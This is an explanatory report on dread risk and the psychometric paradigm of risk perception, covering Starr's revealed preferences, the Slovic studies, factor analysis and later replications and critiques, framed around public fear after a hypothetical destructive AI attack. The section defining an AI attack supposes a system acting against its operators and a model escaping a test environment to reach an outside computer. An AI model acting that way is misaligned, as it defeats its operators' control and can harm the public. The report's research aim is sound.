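# Dread Risk and Public Fear of AI: What Risk-Perception Research Predicts After a Destructive AI Attack

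## What is a dread risk?

A dread risk is a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair, and that frightens them on a gut level. The term comes from the psychology of risk perception, the study of how people judge dangers. Nuclear power is the standard example. The idea dates from the 1970s, when opposition to reactors was delaying new plants in the United States and causing political turmoil in several European countries. Psychologists have since used it to study reactions to bird flu, genetically modified food and financial decisions. AI is a newer candidate. If an AI system caused serious destruction against the wishes of the people running it, research on dread would offer some basis for estimating how frightened the public would be, what people would demand and how long the fear would last.

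In risk-perception research, a hazard is any activity, technology or event that can cause harm. Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, expressed as a number on a rating scale. A hazard's perceived risk can differ greatly from its death toll, as a famous set of rankings showed. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at the institute Decision Research in Oregon, had four groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Slovic reprinted the lists in *Perception of risk* (1987). Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and so did a group of students. Experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth.

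On the rest of the lists, the lay groups saw more risk than the experts in some activities and less in others. In *Rating the Risks*, their 1979 account of the rankings, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noted that the experts judged X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power riskier than the lay groups did. The experts judged mountain climbing and police work much less risky than the lay groups did. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. Members of the Active Club, a service club, ranked nuclear power only eighth.

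### How safe is safe enough?

The rankings grew out of a policy question that Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had posed in 1969: how safe is safe enough? Most technologies cause some deaths, and making them safer costs money or makes them less useful, so at some point a society has to stop adding safety. Starr proposed to infer that point from historical data. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit for each activity. If that is right, researchers can use the method of revealed preferences, which infers what people find acceptable from accident records and economic statistics instead of asking them.

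Starr calculated the deaths per person per hour of exposure for several activities and plotted them against the average yearly benefit to each person involved. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the third power of benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. For the same benefit, the public seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. Quest Consultants, in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, call this 1,000-fold difference a cornerstone in the development of criteria for acceptable risk.

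Starr's result probably should not have spread so widely. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, went back to his data and could not reproduce his curves. The cube law came partly from miners' wages, most of which pay for the work rather than the danger. When they subtracted about two dollars an hour for the basic work, leaving only the part that might compensate for danger, the relation between risk and pay was close to linear. For voluntary activities in general, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities the power was about six, but that curve had only three usable points. Starr had a fourth, natural hazards, but he had placed it arbitrarily because he had no benefit to assign to it. The benefit estimates were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by a different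 but reasonable method.

The two fitted lines also cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risk varies with the level of benefit, and no single ratio can describe it. Otway and Cohen called any such ratio speculative, though they granted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure seem to matter. Starr had hedged his results properly, but other people quoted them as if they were laws of behaviour.

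Better data would not have solved the underlying problem. Whether people accept an activity depends on how dangerous they think it is, what they know about it and whether they feel they have a choice. Accident statistics record how many people died, but not these perceptions.

### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs therefore put Starr's question to people in a 1978 study that used it as the title. Their participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The researchers deliberately chose a mix of 30 items, including sports such as skiing and hunting, dangerous jobs, household goods such as spray cans, and large technologies such as commercial aviation and nuclear power.

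In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with online participants in 2013. Some participants judged only risk and others only benefit. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying from each item across everyone it affects, which for electric power includes coal miners. They sorted the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky and 200 meant twenty times as risky. Those judging benefit sorted and scored the items the same way, considering jobs, money, enjoyment and health but not the dangers. The instructions described the task as difficult, "if not impossible", and compared it with voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, where nobody has all the facts either.

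Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 repeat, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and people wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3. Finally, everyone rated the 30 items on nine qualities, such as how voluntary and how new each risk was.

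In the 1978 results, perceived risk and perceived benefit were only weakly related. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already balanced risks against benefits, because the more dangerous activities should then generally be the more valuable ones. The participants didn't think the balance was right either. They wanted more safety in about half of their judgments, accepted the current level of risk in 40 percent and would have allowed more risk in 10 percent. The riskier an item seemed, the larger the reduction in risk they tended to want, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship).

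When the researchers looked at acceptable risk rather than present risk, they found something like Starr's pattern. People would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, although the correlations were modest, at 0.42 and 0.31. But in this study and its successors, voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that affected how much risk people would accept, along with familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge.

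Fox-Glassman and Weber, with 75 participants from across the United States, largely replicated the 1978 study's ranking of hazards by risk, but not its findings about acceptability. They found no significant link between how risky an item seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be, or between acceptable risk and benefit. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on their list, yet participants asked for almost no reduction. This result makes it harder to predict public demands from public fear. The difference between the studies may partly reflect the original sample, 76 people from what the 1978 researchers called a generally liberal and environmentally minded group.

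Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explained why experts ranked the risks differently by comparing each group's ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately, because lay people also took other things into account when judging risk. Ignorance of the death tolls doesn't fully explain the difference, since people asked to estimate annual deaths directly give figures somewhat like the technical ones.

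Laypeople based much of their judgment of nuclear power's risk on the possibility of disaster. In the study described in *Rating the Risks*, people estimated the death toll if next year were disastrous. Almost 40 percent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The possibility of disaster played only a small role for most of the other 29 items, so it cannot fully explain how laypeople judged risk. But the researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk judgments almost perfectly by combining the death estimates for normal and disastrous years with ratings of two of the nine qualities, dread and deadliness.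 None of the nine predicted the experts' judgments.

The experts' judgements deserve rather little weight in this comparison. The experts who ranked nuclear power twentieth were a heterogeneous group of 15, according to Wright, Bolger and Rowe in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies on the subject and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones social and demographic differences between the groups made the comparison unclear. The finding that lay people mean more by "risk" than a count of deaths is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the experts.

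### Three meanings of "dread"

Researchers use the word "dread" in three ways, and it is easy to slide between them.

The questionnaire measures dread with a single rating from 1, for a risk that people are used to and can consider without much alarm, to 7, for one that they dread greatly, "on the level of a gut reaction". In the 2013 data, nuclear power has the highest average (5.28) and bicycles the lowest (1.61), with motor vehicles at 2.56. Physical danger alone does not determine the rating. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) considered the radiation risks of medical X-rays and nuclear power similar, but pointed out in *Facts vs. Fears* that hardly anyone dreads X-rays. They suspected that nuclear power's reputation comes from nuclear weapons.

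Dread risk, as a statistical dimension, is broader than gut-level dread. Hazards that rate high for gut-level dread also tend to rate high for catastrophe, deadliness and lack of control, and researchers combine these ratings into one score. Slovic and colleagues found this combined score the most useful for prediction. The higher a hazard scored, the riskier lay people judged it to be, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. The individual ratings don't always rise together. In the 2013 data, surgery has a dread rating of 4.58, a little above commercial aviation, but it kills patients one at a time and rates only 2.28 on the scale from chronic to catastrophic. Railways rate 5.08 for catastrophe but only 2.47 for dread.

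The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" to mean a rare event that kills many people at once, regardless of how people rate it in questionnaires. A large terrorist attack is a dread risk in this sense, but smoking is not, however many people it kills in a year. An AI attack could easily fit only one of the two senses. For example, if an AI system wrecked a country's power grid and few people died, the event would not meet Gigerenzer's definition but might still score very high on the statistical dimension. Here, "dread risk" means the dimension unless Gigerenzer's name appears beside it.

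### What counts as an AI attack

In this report, an AI attack is an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and causes serious destruction that society survives. The word "attack" describes what the system does and doesn't imply that the system has malice or feelings.

An AI attack goes against the wishes of the system's operators, whereas in AI misuse people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. A criminal gang that directs a model to shut down a hospital's computers is misusing it. It would be an AI attack if the model shut down the same computers while doing some other task, its operators would have stopped it had they known, and the damage was serious. Patients may fare equally badly in both cases, but misuse leaves a human culprit to blame and pursue, while an AI attack raises the question of whether anybody was in control. Some cases would be mixed, such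 as an operator ordering a small intrusion and getting a vast one, and in the first days the public might not know which kind of event had happened.

To meet the definition, an event must also cause serious destruction. If a model escapes a test environment against its operators' wishes and reaches an outside computer but harms nobody, that is a testing accident, though people may reasonably take it as a warning. The definition also excludes human extinction and any permanent loss of human control, because public fear and demands require a public that can still act on them.

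Most of the 30 items in the 1978 study were activities or technologies with everyday benefits, whereas an AI attack is a single destructive event. The method still applies, at least in part. Slovic and colleagues reported that when researchers divided nuclear power into narrower hazards, including uranium mining, the transport of radioactive waste and reactor accidents, the underlying dimensions and their relation to perceived risk hardly changed.

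## How are ratings turned into a map of hazards?

The 1978 questionnaire produced average ratings of 30 hazards on nine qualities, which researchers call risk characteristics. Many of the characteristics rise and fall together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis can replace the nine with two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk, without losing much information. The two dimensions become the axes of a map, and a hazard's position along each axis is its factor score on that dimension. Psychologists call this method, from questionnaire to map, the psychometric paradigm.

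### The nine scales

Every scale runs from 1 to 7, and people rate all 30 hazards on one characteristic before moving to the next. The wording below follows Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 replication, which stayed close to the original.

| Characteristic | What people judge | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Whether people take on the risk by choice | voluntary | involuntary |
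| Immediacy | Whether death or injury comes at once or later | immediate | delayed |
| Known to those exposed | How precisely the people at risk know the risk | known precisely | not known |
| Known to science | How precisely science knows the risk | known precisely | not known |
| Control | Whether you can avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | Whether the risk is novel or familiar | new | old |
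| Catastrophe | Whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once | chronic | catastrophic |
| Dread | Whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level | common | dread |
| Severity | How likely a mishap or illness is to be fatal | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

On the control and newness scales, a high number is the reassuring end. This will matter for the signs in the arithmetic below.

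The control question covers only whether the person exposed can stay safe through their own skill or care. Commercial aviation scores a low 2.68 because a passenger can do almost nothing in a crash, even though pilots have a great deal of control over their aircraft. If people rated an AI attack on this scale, they would be judging whether a careful member of the public could escape harm, not whether the operators could have stopped the system.

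Surveys measure knowledge on two scales because people may think scientists understand a risk much better than those exposed to it do. In 2013, for example, vaccinations averaged 2.68 for "known to science" and 4.27 for "known to those exposed", where lower scores mean better known.

### From ratings to two dimensions

**Average over people.** In 2013, 75 people rated 30 hazards on nine scales, which makes about 20,000 ratings. The researchers reduced these to 270 averages, one for each hazard on each characteristic:

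x(h, c) = (1/n) × Σ rating(p, h, c)

Here h is a hazard, c a characteristic, p a person and n the number of people. The symbol Σ means "add up", in this case over all the people.

Averaging makes the comparison of hazards more stable but discards the differences between individuals, as Slovic and colleagues acknowledged. Careless answers tend to cancel out, as do personal habits such as never using the ends of a scale. But some of the discarded differences reflect real disagreement. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement between raters to 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.24 to 0.42 on eight of the nine scales in 2013.

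**Standardise.** The averages spread out more on some scales than on others. For "known to science" they ran only from 1.86 to 3.23, while for catastrophe they ran from 2.01 to 6.00. To make the scales comparable, researchers convert each average to a z-score:

z(h, c) = [x(h, c) − m(c)] / s(c)

Here m(c) is the mean rating of the 30 hazards on the characteristic, and s(c) is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the ratings typically lie from that mean. A z-score of +2 means that a hazard's rating is two standard deviations above the mean.

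**Correlate.** The next formula measures how closely two characteristics, c and d, go together:

r(c, d) = (1/30) × Σ z(h, c) × z(h, d)

The sum now runs over the 30 hazards. If hazards high on one characteristic are usually high on the other, most products are positive and r approaches 1. If they are usually low on the other, r approaches −1.

The 2013 correlations show that the nine characteristics form two loose groups. In the first, dread correlates at 0.75 with severity, 0.68 with catastrophe and −0.70 with controllability. In the second, older risks tend to be better known to those exposed to them (a correlation of −0.86). Correlations between the groups are weaker, and dread correlates at only −0.19 with "known to those exposed".

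**Extract the components.** Principal components analysis looks for the weighted sum of the nine characteristics that varies most from hazard to hazard. It then looks for another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the one already found, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Mathematically, each set of weights solves the equation

R v = λ v

where R is the 9-by-9 table of correlations, v is the list of nine weights and λ, the eigenvalue, is the amount of variation the component accounts for. Each standardised characteristic contributes a variance of 1, so the total is 9 and a component's share is λ/9. In 2013 the two largest eigenvalues were 4.23 and 3.31, or 47 and 37 percent of the total. A third component would have added only 6 percent, so Fox-Glassman and Weber stopped at two. Researchers in this field usually call the components factors.

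Multiplying the weights by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the loadings:

ℓ(c) = √λ × v(c)

A loading is the correlation between a characteristic and a factor. A loading near 1 or −1 means the two are strongly related, and a loading near 0 means they are weakly related, if at all.

**Rotate.** The factors that come out of the previous step are sometimes hard to interpret. In 1978 gut-level dread loaded 0.67 on one factor and 0.60 on the other, so it did not clearly belong to either, and the researchers named the pair "technological risk" and "severity". Turning both axes through the same angle θ can help. It leaves the hazards where they are relative to one another but gives each characteristic new loadings:

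new ℓ₁ = ℓ₁ cos θ − ℓ₂ sin θ

new ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ sin θ + ℓ₂ cos θ

The usual way to choose the angle is a rule called varimax, which maximises

V = variance of (new ℓ₁)² + variance of (new ℓ₂)²

with each variance taken over the nine characteristics. Squared loadings vary most when some are large and the rest are close to zero, so varimax pushes each characteristic towards one factor and away from the other.

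Applying this rule to the 1978 loadings, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reprint, rotates the axes by about 25 degrees. Dread then loads 0.83 on the second factor and only 0.35 on the first. Catastrophe and severity also load on the second factor, at 0.76 and 0.87, while both knowledge scales load above 0.9 on the first. The rotated 1978 data look much like the later maps of dread risk and unknown risk.

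*Rating the Risks* used varimax rotation in 1979. Fox-Glassman and Weber tried it on their own data and found that it made the factors no easier to interpret, so they kept the unrotated ones. No single rotation is the correct one, so dread risk is a convenient direction through the data that researchers chose and named.

The 2013 loadings on the second factor are 0.90 for dread, −0.88 for control, 0.85 for catastrophe, 0.67 for severity and 0.65 for voluntariness. People dread the hazards at the high end of this factor, cannot personally control them and did not choose them. These hazards also kill many people at once and are likely to be fatal. The researchers therefore call this factor dread risk. The first factor has its highest loadings on newness, delay and the two knowledge scales, and they call it unknown risk.

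**Compute the scores.** Finally, each hazard gets a score on each factor:

F(h) = (1/λ) × Σ ℓ(c) × z(h, c)

The sum weights the z-score for each of the nine characteristics by its loading, and dividing by λ gives the resulting scores a standard deviation of 1. If the researchers have rotated the loadings, they rotate those scores by the same angle.

### Nuclear power and X-rays

The published 2013 figures are enough to work out dread scores for two radiation technologies. Nuclear power, for example, averaged 2.19 for control, while the mean over the 30 hazards was 4.32 and the standard deviation 0.90. Its z-score is (2.19 − 4.32)/0.90, or −2.37. Multiplying by control's loading of −0.88 gives +2.08, so its low control rating raises its dread score.

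| Characteristic | Loading | Nuclear power: rating | z | Loading × z | X-rays: rating | z | Loading × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | 0.65 | 5.08 | +2.23 | +1.45 | 3.86 | +1.01 | +0.66 |
| Immediacy | −0.18 | 4.39 | +0.61 | −0.11 | 5.74 | +1.63 | −0.29 |
| Known to those exposed | 0.03 | 3.59 | +0.61 | +0.02 | 3.89 | +0.91 | +0.03 |
| Known to science | −0.10 | 2.47 | +0.21 | −0.02 | 2.32 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
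| Control | −0.88 | 2.19 | −2.37 | +2.08 | 3.52 | −0.89 | +0.78 |
| Newness | −0.31 | 3.73 | −2.05 | +0.64 | 4.90 | −0.55 | +0.17 |
| Catastrophe | 0.85 | 5.97 | +2.46 | +2.09 | 2.01 | −1.04 | −0.89 |
| Dread | 0.90 | 5.28 | +2.65 | +2.39 | 2.49 | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Severity | 0.67 | 5.71 | +1.65 | +1.10 | 3.19 | −1.03 | −0.69 |
| **Sum** | | | | **+9.64** | | | **−0.55** |
| **Dread score (sum ÷ 3.31)** | | | | **+2.9** | | | **−0.2** |

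Nuclear power scores almost three standard deviations above the average hazard, and X-rays score slightly below it. Only about a quarter of nuclear power's score comes from the gut-level dread rating. Lack of control and the potential for catastrophe each contribute nearly as much, so a hazard could score fairly high even if people felt only moderate dread when they thought about it.

People see X-rays as less voluntary and less controllable than the average hazard, which raises their dread score. But they also think X-rays harm patients one at a time and seldom kill them, which lowers it. The same calculation with the loadings for unknown risk gives +1.1 for X-rays and +0.8 for nuclear power. So in 2013 people saw the two technologies as about equally unfamiliar, and nearly all of the difference between them was in dread.

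These scores are relative to the other hazards on the list, because the means and standard deviations come from that list. Nuclear power stands out among bicycles, food colouring and power mowers, but it would stand out less among wars and epidemics. Researchers could place an AI attack on the 2013 map by having people rate it on the nine scales and reusing the published means, standard deviations and loadings. But a high score would mean only that the attack was extreme compared with 30 mostly ordinary activities and technologies.

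### The map of 81 hazards

A map can also show only the characteristics that people were asked to rate. The nine scales don't cover whether a risk is fair or whether it threatens future generations. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported three studies with more hazards and more characteristics in *Characterizing Perceived Risk* (1985). The largest produced a map of 81 hazards rated on 18 characteristics, which has become the standard picture of the field.

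The longer list is also more specific. It separates coal miners' lung disease and other illnesses from mining accidents, and the diseases caused by smoking from the fires it causes.

Eleven of the characteristics make up dread risk on this map. At the high end are hazards that people see as

- uncontrollable, dreaded and fatal
- able to kill many people at once, or to cause a global catastrophe
- involuntary and unfairly distributed
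- dangerous to future generations
- increasing and hard to reduce
- a threat to themselves personally.

Hazards score high on unknown risk when they are new, people can't observe them, their harm is delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand them well. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed, but most maps leave it out.

When Slovic and colleagues needed hazards from every part of the map for a later experiment, their choices included these:

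| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| **High unknown** | Microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics | DNA technology, nuclear reactors, orbiting satellites, radioactive waste |
| **Low unknown** | Power mowers, bicycles, automobiles, recreational boating | Coal mining, nerve gas, dams, commercial aviation |

The bottom right corner shows that people can dread a hazard they understand well, such as a dam bursting. The top left corner contains technologies that people think are poorly understood but don't fear much. Microwave ovens were fairly new when this map was made, yet they provoked far less opposition than nuclear reactors, so newness alone is a poor guide to how frightening a technology will be.

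Researchers choose the characteristics based on what they want to explain. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), for instance, adapted the method to find out what people mean when they call something risky to the environment, where the harm may not affect humans.

### What does the dread score predict?

The map is useful because a hazard's dread score predicts how risky people think it is and how much they want its risk reduced and regulated. Slovic and colleagues illustrated the result for regulation by drawing each hazard as a dot, with larger dots for hazards that people wanted regulated more strictly. Hazards with higher dread scores tended to have larger dots.

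The separate ratings help show which characteristics predict perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues correlated each characteristic with perceived risk across the original 30 hazards, using answers from 95 laypeople. The correlation was 0.71 for severity, 0.68 for gut-level dread and 0.30 for catastrophic potential. Voluntariness and controllability had almost no relation to perceived risk (−0.05 and −0.07), even though both belong to the dread dimension on the larger map.

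Voluntariness did surprisingly poorly, given that Starr had treated it as the main influence on which risks society accepts. Two hazards with the same dread score might therefore not seem equally risky. If one gets its score from being deadly and dreaded, and the other from being imposed on people who have no control over it, these data suggest that the deadly one would seem riskier.

In the same answers, perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with the wish to see a risk reduced. This fits the idea that dread makes a hazard seem riskier, and that people want more protection from hazards that seem riskier. But correlations can't establish what causes what. The same people supplied all the ratings, and someone who already thinks an industry is badly regulated may rate its products as more dreadful for that reason. The link between perceived risk and the wish for reduction also did not appear in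 the 2013 repeat, so the evidence for that step is weaker than the evidence that dread raises perceived risk.

Dread scores do not predict how risky experts think a hazard is. *Rating the Risks* reports that the experts' average ratings on the nine characteristics were quite similar to those of the three lay groups. The experts also rated nuclear power as involuntary, catastrophic and dreaded, but they didn't use these characteristics when they judged its risk. Slovic and colleagues presumed that experts focus on annual deaths when they consider the need for regulation, as they do when they judge risk. If so, an expert and a member of the public could agree on every characteristic of a hazard, and on its death toll, and still disagree about how strictly the government should control it.

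## How well does the map hold up?

Researchers who repeat the 1978 study with new people and new lists of hazards usually find a dread dimension, but they find a clear unknown dimension less often. Researchers disagree more about how much of people's fear the map explains, because almost all of the high figures come from ratings averaged over many people.

### The same 30 hazards, 35 years later

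Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013. Their ranking of hazards by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and their ranking by benefit at 0.91. Dread risk seemed to have become more important. It explained 37 percent of the variation in the ratings, up from 21 percent in 1978, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59 to 47 percent.

About half of that growth comes from how the axes were placed. The 1978 figures are for unrotated axes, and rotating them by the varimax rule would have given dread 29 percent and the unknown factor 51 percent. The same rule barely moves the 2013 axes. The rest of the growth may be real, but Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither study had enough participants to compare the factors numerically.

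In 2013 the two factors together accounted for 60 percent of the differences in perceived risk among the 30 hazards. Perceived risk rose with dread, as expected. But as hazards became more unknown, it fell by about as much. Apart from nuclear power, the hazards people considered riskiest were old and familiar, such as handguns, smoking, firefighting and police work.

Using the nine ratings separately instead of the two factors raised the figure to 82 percent, but the individual effects were strange. Gut-level dread and severity had no significant effect of their own, and hazards seemed riskier when people could control them. These results probably mean little, because the nine ratings overlap so much that 30 hazards are too few to separate their effects.

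A longer list of hazards helps with this problem. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed average ratings that Slovic's group had collected from 175 people, covering 84 products, technologies and activities. Once they took other characteristics into account, neither newness nor voluntariness made much difference to dread or perceived risk. A threat to future generations raised both more than anything else they tested. The expected number of deaths raised perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce how much people dread it.

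### New lists of hazards

The original list contains power mowers and spray cans but nothing about the internet or the climate. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) updated it in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asking 382 people online about 24 activities and technologies, nine of them related to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The averaged ratings again produced dread risk and unknown risk, but the individual ratings gave only modest support for the two dimensions.

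In their individual data, people who saw a large benefit in an activity tended to see little risk in it. This relationship was very strong, though averages can hide such a pattern. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between average risk and average benefit across their 30 hazards. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey's study, unlike the 2013 one, asked everyone about both risks and benefits, which may encourage people to make their answers consistent. This may partly explain the difference.

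*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports the largest test so far, the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 hazards collected from English speakers in 2022. The researchers started with more than 10,000 nouns and verbs and kept those that can name a risk, such as vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the hazards were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine characteristics. Using separate groups avoids a problem with the early studies, in which the same people supplied all the ratings.

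The nine characteristics predicted 81.8 percent of the variance in average perceived risk, meaning the differences between hazards, where 100 percent would be perfect prediction. Hussain and colleagues repeatedly fitted their formula to some of the hazards and tested it on the others, so the figure measures how well the method works for hazards that weren't used to build the formula. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the method to something new.

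The Basel data support the map's two axes less well. The first component, which combines dread, deadliness and related qualities, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, so it could account for about two thirds of the variance. The second component captured only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. It also wasn't a clean measure of unknown risk, because newness, and whether a risk is unknown to the people exposed, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second. Hussain and colleagues suspect that a two-dimensional map is too simple for a list this large.

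The results depend on the choice of characteristics as well as the choice of hazards. For *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (2005), Willis, DeKay and colleagues had 125 people rate 83 environmental hazards on 39 characteristics. They found six dimensions, including damage to nature, harm to humans, ugliness and how well governments can control the hazard. Researchers who ask about more characteristics can find more dimensions, and there is no single correct number of them.

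The nine standard scales also miss part of what makes a hazard seem risky. Hussain and colleagues built a numerical profile of each word from the associations people gave it in a large word-association study. Adding these profiles to the nine ratings raised the explained variance from 81.8 to 91.0 percent. Much of what the profiles added was related to a word's emotional tone and how common it is. The role of emotional tone is a little surprising, because one of the nine scales already measures gut-level dread.

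The map's dread factor can also split in two, as it did in research on disease outbreaks. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers Americans' views of the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. When people rate a single hazard, factor analysis shows which ratings vary together from person to person. Catastrophe, dread and deadliness always formed one factor, and the two knowledge ratings always belonged to another. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure split off into a third. If that happened with an AI attack, a single dread score would not show whether people were frightened because the attack was deadly or because they could do nothing to protect themselves.

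### The trouble with averages

Lennart Sjöberg, a risk researcher at the Stockholm School of Economics, has been the map's most persistent critic. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches to Risk Perception* (1996), he argued that the map's apparent explanatory power rests on a "statistical illusion", because averaging ratings across people removes most of the disagreement that a theory of risk perception should explain. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he estimated that the method explains about 20 percent of the variance among individuals, not 60 percent or more.

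In an invented example of how this can happen, four people rate three hazards for dread and for risk on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Bicycles: dread, risk | Dams: dread, risk | Nuclear power: dread, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 7 |
| Ben | 3, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Carla | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| David | 1, 1 | 3, 5 | 7, 5 |
| **Average** | **2, 2** | **4, 4** | **6, 6** |

In the bottom row, dread and risk match exactly, so dread explains 100 percent of the variance in risk. But for any one hazard, dread explains none of the differences between people's risk ratings. Carla and David dread nuclear power more than Anna and Ben do, yet both pairs give it an average risk of 6. The same is true of bicycles and dams. Averaging cancels out the individual differences and leaves the broad agreement that nuclear power is worse than dams and dams are worse than bicycles.

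The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relationship between group averages also holds for individuals. According to Willis and colleagues, when Slovic's group reanalysed their own ratings in 1986, the correlation between dread and perceived risk fell from 0.68 in the averages to about 0.19 among people judging the same hazard, where dread accounted for less than 4 percent of the variance in perceived risk.

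Combining several characteristics improves the predictions somewhat. Willis and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to predict differences in how risky people consider the same hazard. Gardner and Gould used four characteristics and explained 29 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 14 percent for nuclear weapons to 46 percent for handguns. Two studies that used nine characteristics explained an average of 22 and 24 percent.

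### The defenders' reply

Willis and colleagues, including Baruch Fischhoff from the original 1978 study, accepted that averaging raises the figures but objected that the critics had changed two things at once. The traditional analysis uses averages to study why people see some hazards as riskier than others. The critics switched to individual answers, and they also studied a different question, which was why some people see more risk than others in the same hazard.

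In the invented example, we can keep the original question and drop only the averaging. Across the three hazards, Anna's dread explains 25 percent of the variance in her risk ratings. The figure is 100 percent for Ben, 89 for Carla and 57 for David, for an average of 68. So individuals' risk ratings can still follow their dread fairly closely from one hazard to the next, even though dread doesn't help explain why Anna and David disagree about dams.

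To separate the two effects in real data, Willis and colleagues had 30 people each rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 characteristics. They reduced the characteristics to three factors and used these to predict overall risk in four ways.

| Variance explained in perceived risk | Averaged ratings | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Why some hazards seem riskier than others | 81% | 62% |
| Why some people see more risk than others | 66% | 48% |

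Going from averaged to individual ratings lowers the map's explanatory power by about 18 or 19 percentage points, and changing the question lowers it by about 15. The critics had roughly compared the 81 percent with the 48 percent, which attributes the whole drop to averaging when averaging accounts for only part of it. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) reports the same test in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards, and the two effects were again similar in size.

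The map can also do badly at explaining disagreement because people barely disagree. If nearly everyone dreads nuclear weapons and considers them very risky, the explained variance will be low even if dread is the reason for everyone's judgment. That could be why Gardner and Gould's lowest figure was for nuclear weapons.

This reply doesn't fully answer Sjöberg's criticism. The 30 participants were well educated, and 43 percent had a graduate degree, so they may have answered more consistently than most people would. Earlier studies had explained only 20 to 29 percent of the differences between people, compared with 48 percent in this one. The averages for individuals also hide a wide range. When Willis and colleagues analysed each person separately, the three factors explained 87 percent of the variance for one person and 22 percent for another. But the reply does show that the 1978 method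 works for the question it was designed to answer. The high figures would create an illusion only if someone used them to claim an understanding of individuals.

### Who is afraid, and why?

Other theories of risk perception start from the differences between people.

Mary Douglas, an anthropologist, and Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, proposed in 1982 that the dangers people worry about depend on the way of life they prefer. Under this cultural theory, someone who wants a more equal society and distrusts big business has a reason to take industrial pollution seriously, while someone who admires enterprise has a reason to play it down. *Cultural Theory and Risk: A Review* explains that, on this view, arguments about risk are inseparable from arguments about power, justice and legitimacy, so a dispute over a reactor is partly about who gets to decide.

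Cultural theory has done poorly in surveys that test whether people's views on hierarchy, equality and individual freedom predict how risky they think a hazard is. Sjöberg's 1996 review found that these worldviews explained only about 5 percent of the variance in perceived risk, compared with about 20 percent for the psychometric scales. The comparison is somewhat unfair to cultural theory, though, because the psychometric scales ask about the hazard itself, and someone who calls a hazard deadly and dreadful is likely to call it risky too. A question about social equality is much less directly related to nuclear waste, so even a weak link between the two is informative.

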